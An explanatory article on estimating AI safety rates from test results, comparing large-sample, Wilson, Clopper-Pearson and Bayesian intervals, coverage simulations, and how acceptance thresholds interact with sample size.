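# Interval estimates of AI safety rates and the thresholds for accepting a system

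## Safety rates, intervals and acceptance thresholds

In a safety test of an AI system, an evaluation team usually gives the system a set of prompts, a person or another model labels each reply safe or unsafe, and the team counts the unsafe replies. The team uses this count to estimate the system's safety rate, which is the share of replies that would be safe if testing continued indefinitely under the same conditions. A limited test cannot determine this rate exactly, so the team should give the estimate as a range. The team, or whoever relies on its work, then has to decide whether the rate is high enough to accept the system for a given use. That decision requires a threshold and a rule for comparing the range with it.

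### The rate behind the count

In a test of 100 independent prompts, a system gives 2 unsafe replies, which is k = 2 failures in n = 100 trials. The observed safety rate, or point estimate, is 98%. The true failure rate, p, is the long-run share of unsafe replies, which no one can observe directly. The true safety rate is 1 − p.

If every trial has the same chance p of failing, and no trial affects another, then the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

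P(k failures in n trials) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n trials fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that evaluators commonly assume benchmark questions are independent trials. This assumption can easily be wrong, since ten paraphrases of one question are not independent. The CLT in the title is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual error bars in large samples.

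The formula shows how much scores vary by chance alone. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 2%, and a hundred teams each test the system on 100 fresh prompts. On average, about 13 teams will see no failures, 27 will see exactly two, and 5 will see five or more. Two teams could therefore test the same system correctly and report scores of 100% and 95%. This variation comes partly from which prompts are drawn and partly from the system, since a language model usually picks its words with some randomness and can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds hardware, test environments and the evaluation procedure to the sources of variation, and criticises pipelines that treat models as deterministic.

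In practice, a team knows the number of failures and wants to estimate the rate. A system with a 1% failure rate produces exactly two failures in about 18% of such tests, and one with a 4% rate does so in about 14%. Two failures therefore do little to distinguish a 1% rate from a 4% rate. They are strong evidence against a 10% rate, which would produce exactly two failures in only about one test in 600.

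The rate also depends as much on the test as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the way testers elicit replies, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling protocol changes the observed harm rate, even if the model stays the same. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes the same point from laboratory practice. A model that can spot errors planted in published lab protocols has not shown that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. So "98% safe" means 98% safe when tested with a particular set of prompts, grading rule and unit of testing.

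### Intervals and coverage

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated studies, produces ranges containing the true rate 95% of the time. The standards body ASTM states in its rules for industrial sampling that the confidence level refers only to the long-run proportion of cases (ASTM, 2018). In an example from *Confidence intervals*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an inspector finds 4 defective items among 20, an observed rate of 20%, and the 90% confidence interval runs from about 7% to about 40%. The true defect rate either lies in that range or it does not, and the 90% is the share of such ranges that would contain the true rate if inspectors repeated the exercise indefinitely.

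Most people would rather be told that the true rate has a 90% probability of lying between 7% and 40%. A credible interval supports this kind of statement. To get one, the team first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then updates them on the test results (the posterior), and reports a range that contains the stated share of the posterior probability. Two teams with different priors can get different credible intervals from the same test results. Bowyer and colleagues say that readers often mistake confidence intervals for credible intervals.

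Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true rate. It can differ from the stated percentage, which statisticians call nominal coverage. Researchers check coverage by simulation. They fix a true rate, generate thousands of artificial tests from it, build an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain that rate. If fewer than 95% of a method's "95%" intervals do, the method overstates how precisely the system's true rate is known. Coverage above 95% is safe but wasteful, because the intervals are wider than necessary and narrowing them takes extra testing.

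### One-sided bounds, and which side matters

A two-sided interval guards against error in both directions. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough usually worries only that it is less safe than estimated, since it does no harm if the system turns out safer. A one-sided interval leaves the harmless end open, which ASTM (2009) defines as setting that end at infinity or at a natural limit such as zero. *Confidence Interval Estimators*, course notes by Maghsoodloo (2015), bases the choice of side on whether smaller or larger values of the quantity are better.

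In lecture notes, Scholz builds a two-sided interval from two one-sided bounds, each with half the permitted chance of a miss. A two-sided 90% interval allows a 5% chance of a miss at each end, so either end alone is a one-sided 95% bound. A report that gives "the 95% lower bound" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the bound is one-sided or the lower end of a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound is closer to the observed score.

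Safety and failure rates add up to one, so an upper bound on the failure rate also gives a lower bound on the safety rate. In the inspection example, the inspector found that 80% of the items checked were good. With 95% one-sided confidence, the defect rate is at most about 40%, so the share of good items is at least about 60%.

The direction reverses for dangerous capabilities, where a high score on a harmful task, or a proxy for one, is a bad result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the aim of such an evaluation as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold that unlocks severe harm. To provide reassurance, evaluators need an upper bound on capability that is below that threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes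 a sample passage in which a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, "rules out" expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. Suppose the test has 48 questions, the size in another of the standard's examples, and the model gets 26 right, for a score of 54%. That is below 60%, but a model whose true score was exactly 60% would score that low or lower about one time in four. The standard therefore calls for reports to state the number of questions and some measure of uncertainty.

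Upper bounds on capability can be very loose. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number of very long ones, the upper bound for that model fell from more than four times the point estimate to 2.3 times. More trials helped, but they had to be hard enough for the model to fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The problem has continued with newer models, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues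 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

A statistical upper bound accounts for sampling error but not for skills that the testers failed to elicit. Better prompting or better software around the model may draw out more capability than the testers did, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins.

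### Thresholds and the two errors

The acceptance threshold is the safety rate that a system must reach. It is chosen separately from the confidence level, though the two are easy to confuse because both are percentages. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, fixes in advance the rule that the one-sided 95% upper bound on a certain error rate must be at most 0.20. The 0.20 is the highest error rate the experimenters will tolerate, which they call an operational tolerance for this experiment and not a universal standard. The 95% is how sure they want to be that the error rate is within that limit.

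A rule can also ignore confidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system is acceptable because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. The example includes neither the number of tests nor an interval, although the same passage recommends confidence bounds. The gap might be convincing after a thousand tests, but a score of 0.18 could also come from two failures in eleven tests, which would be much weaker evidence.

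Any acceptance rule that relies on a sample can make two kinds of error. It can pass a system whose true safety rate is below the threshold (false acceptance) or fail one whose true rate meets it (false rejection). NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the same errors in factory inspection, where an inspector tests n items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. The chance of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk, because the producer bears the loss, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk. Typical values for each range from 0.01 to 0.2.

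Both risks depend on n. For example, a rule might accept a system whenever at least 95% of its observed replies are safe. The binomial formula then gives the following chances of wrongly accepting a system that is really 92% safe and of wrongly rejecting one that is really 97% safe.

| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance of accepting the 92% system | Chance of rejecting the 97% system |
|---|---|---|---|
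| 20 | 1 | 52% | 12% |
| 100 | 5 | 18% | 8% |
| 400 | 20 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

With 20 prompts, the rule stops the worse system only about half the time. At a fixed number of prompts, the team can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If it allows three failures in 100 instead of five, false acceptance of the 92% system drops to about 4%, but false rejection of the 97% system rises to about 35%. To lower both, the team has to test more prompts. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, recommends plotting the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate before testing starts, so that planners can see how much testing their requirements call for.

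Systems close to the threshold remain hard to classify. A system that is 94.9% safe should fail, yet the observed-share rule accepts it more than half the time at all three sample sizes in the table. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying control policies trained by reinforcement learning, finds that about 45 test episodes without a failure are enough to show, at 90% confidence, a failure rate of at most 5%. The number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the limit.

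Failing to show that a system breaks a limit is also different from showing that it meets the limit. In NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, 26 of 200 wafers (13%) from a new process have defects, compared with a historical maximum of 10%. The lower confidence bound on the defect rate is about 9.6%, so the data do not establish that the new process is worse. But with 13% of the sample defective, they also give little evidence that the defect rate is at most 10%.

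It also matters which error rate is quoted. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), a paper on robotic inspection, distinguishes the chance that an item is both bad and accepted from the chance that a bad item is accepted. If one system in ten is only 92% safe and the rule passes 18% of those, then false acceptances make up 1.8% of all decisions. The 18% and 1.8% describe the same rule, and the 1.8% looks good mainly because bad systems are uncommon.

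### Two failures in a hundred

If the system in the test of 100 independent prompts with 2 unsafe replies must be at least 95% safe, anyone who looks only at the point estimate will accept it, because the observed rate is 98%. Among rules that allow for sampling error, some accept the system and others reject it on the same counts, depending on how the team builds its interval and the confidence level it requires.

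There are five competing views on cases like this. Some researchers attach a standard error to every benchmark score, while others want intervals designed for small tests. A stricter group would accept a system only if the lower confidence bound reaches the threshold. Bayesians would report the probability that the system meets the requirement and weigh the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting it. Sceptics hold that testing cannot certify safety against very rare harms. These groups disagree about which questions and users the interval describes, how to handle grader mistakes and artificial test conditions, how testing repeatedly and for many hazards affects the stated confidence, and who bears the burden of proof when the interval includes the threshold.

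## Error bars on every benchmark score

The simplest way to allow for sampling error is to report a standard error with every score. In language-model testing, this practice owes most to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Miller argued that evaluations are experiments, and that AI developers were leaving out the analysis other sciences expect. They reported benchmark scores with the highest in bold, usually without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Some already reported uncertainty: Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, showed confidence intervals, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included simple ones. Miller added a single framework for analysing one score, comparing two and planning the size of a test, mostly using data that developers already had.

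### From a score to an interval

The framework treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The goal is to learn the average score over that population, because it should carry over to a new test of the same kind. The observed score is only an estimate of this average. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain summary of the paper, describes the average as the model's underlying skill, as distinct from its luck with the questions.

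For a pass-or-fail test, the standard error takes a few lines to derive. Score each reply 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and let s be the true safety rate. The average of a single score is s. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − s)² with probability s, and s² with probability 1 − s, which works out at s(1 − s) overall. This is the variance of one score. Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n replies has a variance of n × s(1 − s). Dividing the total by n to get the observed share divides the variance by n², which leaves s(1 − s)/n. The standard error is the square root:

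SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Since no one knows s, the team uses the observed share instead. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

For 98 safe replies out of 100, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.7 points, so the team reports 98% ± 2.7 points. The lower end is about 95.3%, so the system passes if it must be at least 95% safe.

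The system passes narrowly. One more unsafe reply would have lowered the result to 97% ± 3.3 points, and the system would have failed with a lower end of 93.7%. The upper end of the original interval is 100.7%, which is impossible and a sign that the formula is unreliable with so few failures. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, the team has to run four times as many prompts to halve the ± figure. For example, 8 failures in 400 prompts gives 98% ± 1.4 points.

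When graders rate replies on a scale, for instance from 0 for harmless to 1 for severe, the team replaces s(1 − s) with the variance of the observed scores. Miller found that the Llama 3 report used the pass-or-fail formula even for benchmarks with fractional scores. That made some error bars too wide, since scores between 0 and 1 vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. The bars were probably too narrow on reading-comprehension tests, because several questions share a passage and are not independent.

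### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says this means the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Judging whether the improvement is real requires the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

If the team tests two models on separate sets of prompts, the squared standard errors of their scores add, so the difference between the scores is noisier than either score. The team can get a smaller standard error by giving both models the same prompts, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt, and computing the standard error from those differences. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty.

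Suppose an old model gives unsafe replies to 20 of 500 prompts and its successor to 10, and that 8 prompts draw unsafe replies from both. The safety rate has risen from 96% to 98%. If an analyst treats the two sets of replies as independent samples, the improvement is 2 points ± 2.1, which is compatible with no improvement. Comparing the same replies prompt by prompt gives a narrower interval. The successor did better on 12 prompts, worse on 2 and the same on 486. The standard error of the mean difference is about 0.74 points, so the improvement is 2 points ± 1.5, which excludes zero.

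It depends on how closely the two sets of scores are related. In the example their correlation is about 0.55. Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, though those mostly measure capability, and safety prompts may behave differently. An outside reader who has only the two scores and their standard errors cannot make the correction. With the correlation r as well, the calculation is easy:

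SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

For this reason Miller asks developers to publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models.

Miller also holds that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside other models' scores. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but accepting a system requires comparing its score with a fixed threshold. The successor in the example is clearly safer than the old model, yet its interval is 98% ± 1.2 points, so it would be rejected if the lower end, 96.8%, had to reach 97%.

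### Asking the same question several times

The variance of a score splits into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the model's answers:

variance of one score = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If the team asks each question K times and averages the scores, the within-question variance is divided by K and the between-question variance stays the same. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the between-question variance 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6. In that example, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

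In a safety test, the benefit of repeated answers depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If a system with a 2% failure rate always fails on the same 2% of prompts, repeated answers add no precision. If every prompt carries the same 2% risk, five answers to each of 100 prompts give the same precision as single answers to 500. Real systems presumably fall between these cases. Suppose one prompt in ten has a 20% chance of drawing an unsafe reply and the others have none. Five answers per prompt would then narrow the interval for 100 prompts from ±2.7 points to about ±1.6. The team has to average the answers to each prompt before computing the standard error. Treating them as 500 independent trials would give ±1.2 points, which overstates the precision.

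Miller advises against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, just to reduce the variation in its answers to the same question. The exception is when the low setting is the one under study. In one of the paper's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, though the underlying model is the same. A safety team that did this could end up measuring a configuration that users never encounter. Another of Miller's techniques removes the within-question noise entirely by scoring a multiple-choice question on the probability the model gives to the right option, but it is of little use when the harm lies in the content of a long reply.

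### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A team can work out before testing how many prompts it needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect and V is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 for 80% power. With V = 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, Miller gets 969 questions and therefore suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 appears to be a mistake. Miller takes it from a case with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, for which the paper's own formula gives 1/12 and about 727 questions. The recommended 1,000 was a round number anyway, and the correction doesn't change its order of magnitude.

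Safety comparisons often need far more prompts, because the differences that matter are smaller. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test needs 4,670. A comparison using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that fall only about 23% of the time, and none of the eight public test suites in Kaur's analysis reaches 80%.

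These figures treat the two models' results as separate samples. If both models answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5, a one-sided test would need only about 1,900 prompts, which is still nearly four times the size of AdvBench. A test the size of AdvBench would also usually miss a deterioration. If a new model's harm rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the likely result would be "no significant difference", which a developer could easily present as reassurance.

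### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score. This lets analysts combine standard errors or convert them into intervals at any confidence level. Other readers can be misled, particularly by charts. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo points out that an error bar extending one standard error either side of the score has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but people tend to read it as close to certain. Arawjo recommends that developers draw 95% intervals by default, label them, and also report the standard error.

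Whether a margin is one standard error or a 95% interval can determine whether a system is accepted. For 2 failures in 100, the score is 98% ± 1.4 with one standard error and 98% ± 2.7 with a 95% interval. If acceptance required the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 96%, someone who mistook the standard error for that interval would put the lower end at 96.6% and accept the system, even though the correct lower end is 95.3%.

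Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is an unreliable way to compare them, even with 95% intervals. If two independent, equally precise scores have one-standard-error bars that just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If their 95% intervals just touch, that probability falls to about 0.6%, so a reader who requires a gap between the intervals will miss many real differences. An interval for the difference itself avoids both problems. Arawjo also worries that the hard ends of error bars encourage people to treat values just inside and just outside them as fundamentally different, and proposes bars that fade out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. This might help when a threshold falls near the end of an interval, although the team must still decide whether the system passes.

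### What developers disclose

Statistical advice has multiplied since 2024. A tutorial for the 2025 ICLR conference, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reworked a recent paper to show how basic statistics can temper its conclusions. Inspect, the UK government's open-source testing software, computes standard errors automatically. Published results have been slower to change. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Some of the others may still have shown error bars, which are not tests, and the review covered research benchmarks, not developers' safety reports. Even so, the figure suggests that most benchmark builders do not analyse their results as an experimenter would.

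Developers now put error bars on their charts more often, but it can be hard to tell what the bars mean. In Arawjo's survey of recent charts of capability results, Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system, while Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, printed an unlabelled ± figure. Anthropic said it computed its bars by "bootstrap sampling", which means redrawing the data at random many times, but did not say whether they were standard errors or intervals. Only METR drew clearly labelled 95% intervals.

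The more basic problem for safety results is missing counts. In July 2026 Kaur published a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers. Across all nine, only one harm rate came with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot check a ± figure or calculate one. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how much related trials repeated one another.

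One of the nine is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, so the review also covers older practice. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur notes that even from these exact counts, readers cannot work out the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what a user would experience.

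### What reporting guidance asks for

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST also issued a report on more elaborate statistical models, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Arawjo observes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, in their proposed guidelines, ask for confidence intervals but let evaluators choose the method, which is a problem when the test is small.

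In July, nine national governments and the European Union built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The document gives useful advice on power and sample size, but it is mainly about capability tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, or the two kinds of test that produce most safety rates: red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

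Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026 address safety tests. As Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants developers to state uncertainty so that readers can separate real improvements from noise. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests is more specific about sample size, and Kaur's template is the most specific of the three.

| Guidance | Type of test | Statistical content |
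|---|---|---|
| International Network | Automated tests, mostly of capability | Analyse power when choosing a benchmark; balance the number of questions and repeats against cost |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Safety tests | Report uncertainty; check AI graders against people; document the test configuration |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests | Give the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty |
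| Kaur | Red-team tests that find no harm | Give exact failures and trials in the same unit, answers per prompt, an upper confidence bound, power, and the smallest detectable difference, fixed in advance |

Reporting "98% ± 2.7 points, 100 prompts" alone would satisfy STREAM's statistical minimum and let a reader calculate that there were two failures. Kaur's template has 22 entries, and the basic ones would have prevented the confusion over Claude 2. Kaur maintains that laboratories already have all the data the template requires. This is plausible for the counts and the number of answers per prompt, but less so for how often the testing procedure would draw harmful output from a model that is in fact acceptable, which Kaur concedes is difficult to estimate.

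## Intervals built for small tests

The margin in "98% ± 2.7 points" comes from a formula that assumes a large sample, but many safety tests are small. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that scores need error bars but object to computing them this way. They argue that methods based on the central limit theorem work well for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but usually make error bars too narrow for tests with tens or low hundreds. They also argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

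They expect small tests to become more common because good questions are expensive to produce. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to build. MLE-bench tests AI agents on only 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath divides about 300 mathematics problems among 23 categories, some with fewer than three. A large benchmark can also be a collection of small ones. A safety team that spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over 20 types of harm has only 50 for estimating each rate.

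### Where the usual formula fails

The large-sample formula estimates the margin of error from the observed score. If every reply is safe, the observed share is 1, the standard error √(1 × 0 / n) is zero, and the interval is 100% ± 0, whether the test had one reply or 1,000. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, reports a model that fails on all 180 prompts. The large-sample interval for its failure rate runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%. By symmetry, 180 safe replies would give the same two intervals for the safety rate. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of how well models use software tools.

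With a few failures, the interval runs past 100% instead. The condition that Bowyer and colleagues give implies that this happens with one, two or three failures in any test of 14 or more prompts, even a test of 10,000.

A team could cut the interval off at 100%, but the lower end would still be too high after a lucky test, because luck both raises the score and narrows the interval. With one failure in 100 prompts, the team would report 99% ± 2.0 points, and with five, it would report 95% ± 4.3 points.

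### Three alternatives

The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, contains every possible true rate s that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 98%, where the standard error is computed from s instead of from the observed score. At s = 93%, one standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 100) = 2.55 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.0 points, which is the gap between 93% and 98%, so 93% is the lowest true rate compatible with the result. The large-sample formula uses a standard error of 1.4 points for every true rate, which is right for a system that is 98% safe but too small for one that is 93% safe.

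Writing ŝ for the observed share and z for 1.96, the two ends of the Wilson interval are:

( ŝ + z²/2n ± z × √( ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 2 failures in 100 replies, the Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. Its midpoint is 96.2%, below the observed 98%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that this midpoint is the score the team would get by adding about four imaginary replies, half of them safe and half unsafe. A simpler version, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds two of each and then applies the usual formula, which gives 92.5% to 99.8%.

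The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the safety rate at which the team would have a 2.5% chance of seeing two failures or fewer. Its upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. In the example, the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. If there are no failures, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n), which is 96.4% for 100 prompts.

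The flat-prior Bayesian interval is a credible interval that starts from the assumption that every safety rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After a safe replies and b unsafe ones, the posterior is a Beta(1 + a, 1 + b) distribution. For the example, this is Beta(99, 3), and its middle 95% runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, found a close link between this interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval. The Clopper-Pearson lower end equals the flat-prior lower end calculated with one safe reply removed from the data, and the upper end equals the flat-prior upper end calculated with one unsafe reply removed. The Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore slightly wider.

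| Interval | 2 unsafe in 100 | 0 unsafe in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 95.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 93.0% to 99.4% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 93.0% to 99.8% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Flat-prior Bayesian | 93.0% to 99.4% | 96.4% to 99.97% |

Each alternative takes a line or two of code with SciPy, a standard Python library. The slowest of the more elaborate Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues timed took 200 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run a language model. Some researchers have already switched. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots step in to protect a user, ran 30 trials per condition and used Wilson intervals because many behaviours appeared in all of the trials or none. For a behaviour that appeared in all 30, the interval is 88.6% to 100%.

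### The effect on acceptance

Suppose a system must be at least 95% safe, and the team accepts it if the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is at least 95%. The lower end should exceed the true rate in only 2.5% of tests, so a system with a failure rate of exactly 5% should pass about 2.5% of the time.

With 100 prompts, a system passes under the large-sample interval if it has at most two failures. The borderline system has an 11.8% chance of passing, nearly five times the intended rate. Under the other three intervals, a system passes only if it has no failures, and the borderline system's chance falls to 0.6%. This is stricter than intended, but allowing one failure would raise the chance to 3.7%, which is above the intended rate.

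| Prompts | Threshold | Failures allowed, large-sample | Borderline system passes | Failures allowed, other three | Borderline system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 2 | 11.8% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 95% | 13 | 6.1% | 11 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5 | 6.6% | 3 | 1.0% |

The last row shows that the formula can be unreliable even with a large number of prompts. A system at a 99% threshold produces only about ten failures on the 1,000 questions that Miller recommends, and the formula depends on having enough failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, warned that the coverage of the large-sample interval is erratic and that textbook rules about when to use it "cannot be trusted". Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which it becomes reliable. They accept that it is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but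 say that a team can rarely know this in advance.

The better intervals are easy to compute, but they may show that the test was too small. A system that is really 98% safe gets through 100 prompts without a failure only 13% of the time, so a team that allows no failures would usually reject it. Using the large-sample interval, the team would accept it 68% of the time. With 400 prompts and 11 failures allowed, the system would pass 89% of the time.

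### What the simulations found

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They built intervals at 100 confidence levels, from 80% to 99.5%.

On 100-question tests, the 95% large-sample intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals also had lower coverage than stated. After a perfect score they have zero width, because every resample of 100 safe replies contains only safe replies. Wilson and flat-prior intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every test size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals exceeded theirs.

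The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the large-sample formula is less accurate for rates near either end. Arawjo's simulations for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI tests, include more extreme cases. They were published in September 2026 and use 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 artificial tests for each combination of rate and sample size. The "t" interval in the results replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number in small samples.

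| 95% interval | 15 trials | 30 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| t | 72.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Flat-prior Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

The coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 trials. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials.

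The worst cases in the table are roughly what the binomial formula predicts for ten trials of a system that is 98% safe. About 82% of such tests find no failures, and the large-sample interval then puts the safety rate at exactly 100%. The flat-prior interval excludes the true rate in the other 18%, because even a single failure lowers its upper end to 97.7%. The large-sample error is much worse for someone deciding whether to accept the system, because it makes the system look safer than it is.

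The large-sample formula did better on real results than on simulated ones. Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' full results on larger benchmarks, treating the full score as the true value. Large-sample coverage was 84.9% with 15 trials and 94.9% with 100, compared with about 96% for Wilson intervals at both sizes. Scores on those benchmarks were presumably less extreme than many of the simulated ones, but a well-behaved system's score on a safety test is closer to the extremes.

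Anglin ran separate simulations for people who use language models to classify texts, with samples of 10 to 250, and got the same ranking. When the true rate was high and there were fewer than 50 trials, large-sample intervals often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all performed well.

### Systems that rarely fail

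The main comparison by Bowyer and colleagues favours Bayesian intervals. They draw the true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which guarantees that a 95% credible interval contains the true rate 95% of the time on average. The good result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on real systems.

The paper also repeated the simulation with true rates clustered around 50%, 83% and 17%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the true rates didn't match the flat prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in the smallest tests, but the excess width shrank quickly as the tests grew. The Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally at least as high as that of the large-sample intervals.

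These checks stop short of the 98% or 99% that a developer might hope to show. The binomial formula gives the exact coverage there for a test of 100 prompts:

| True safety rate | Large-sample | Wilson | Flat-prior Bayesian | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 98% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

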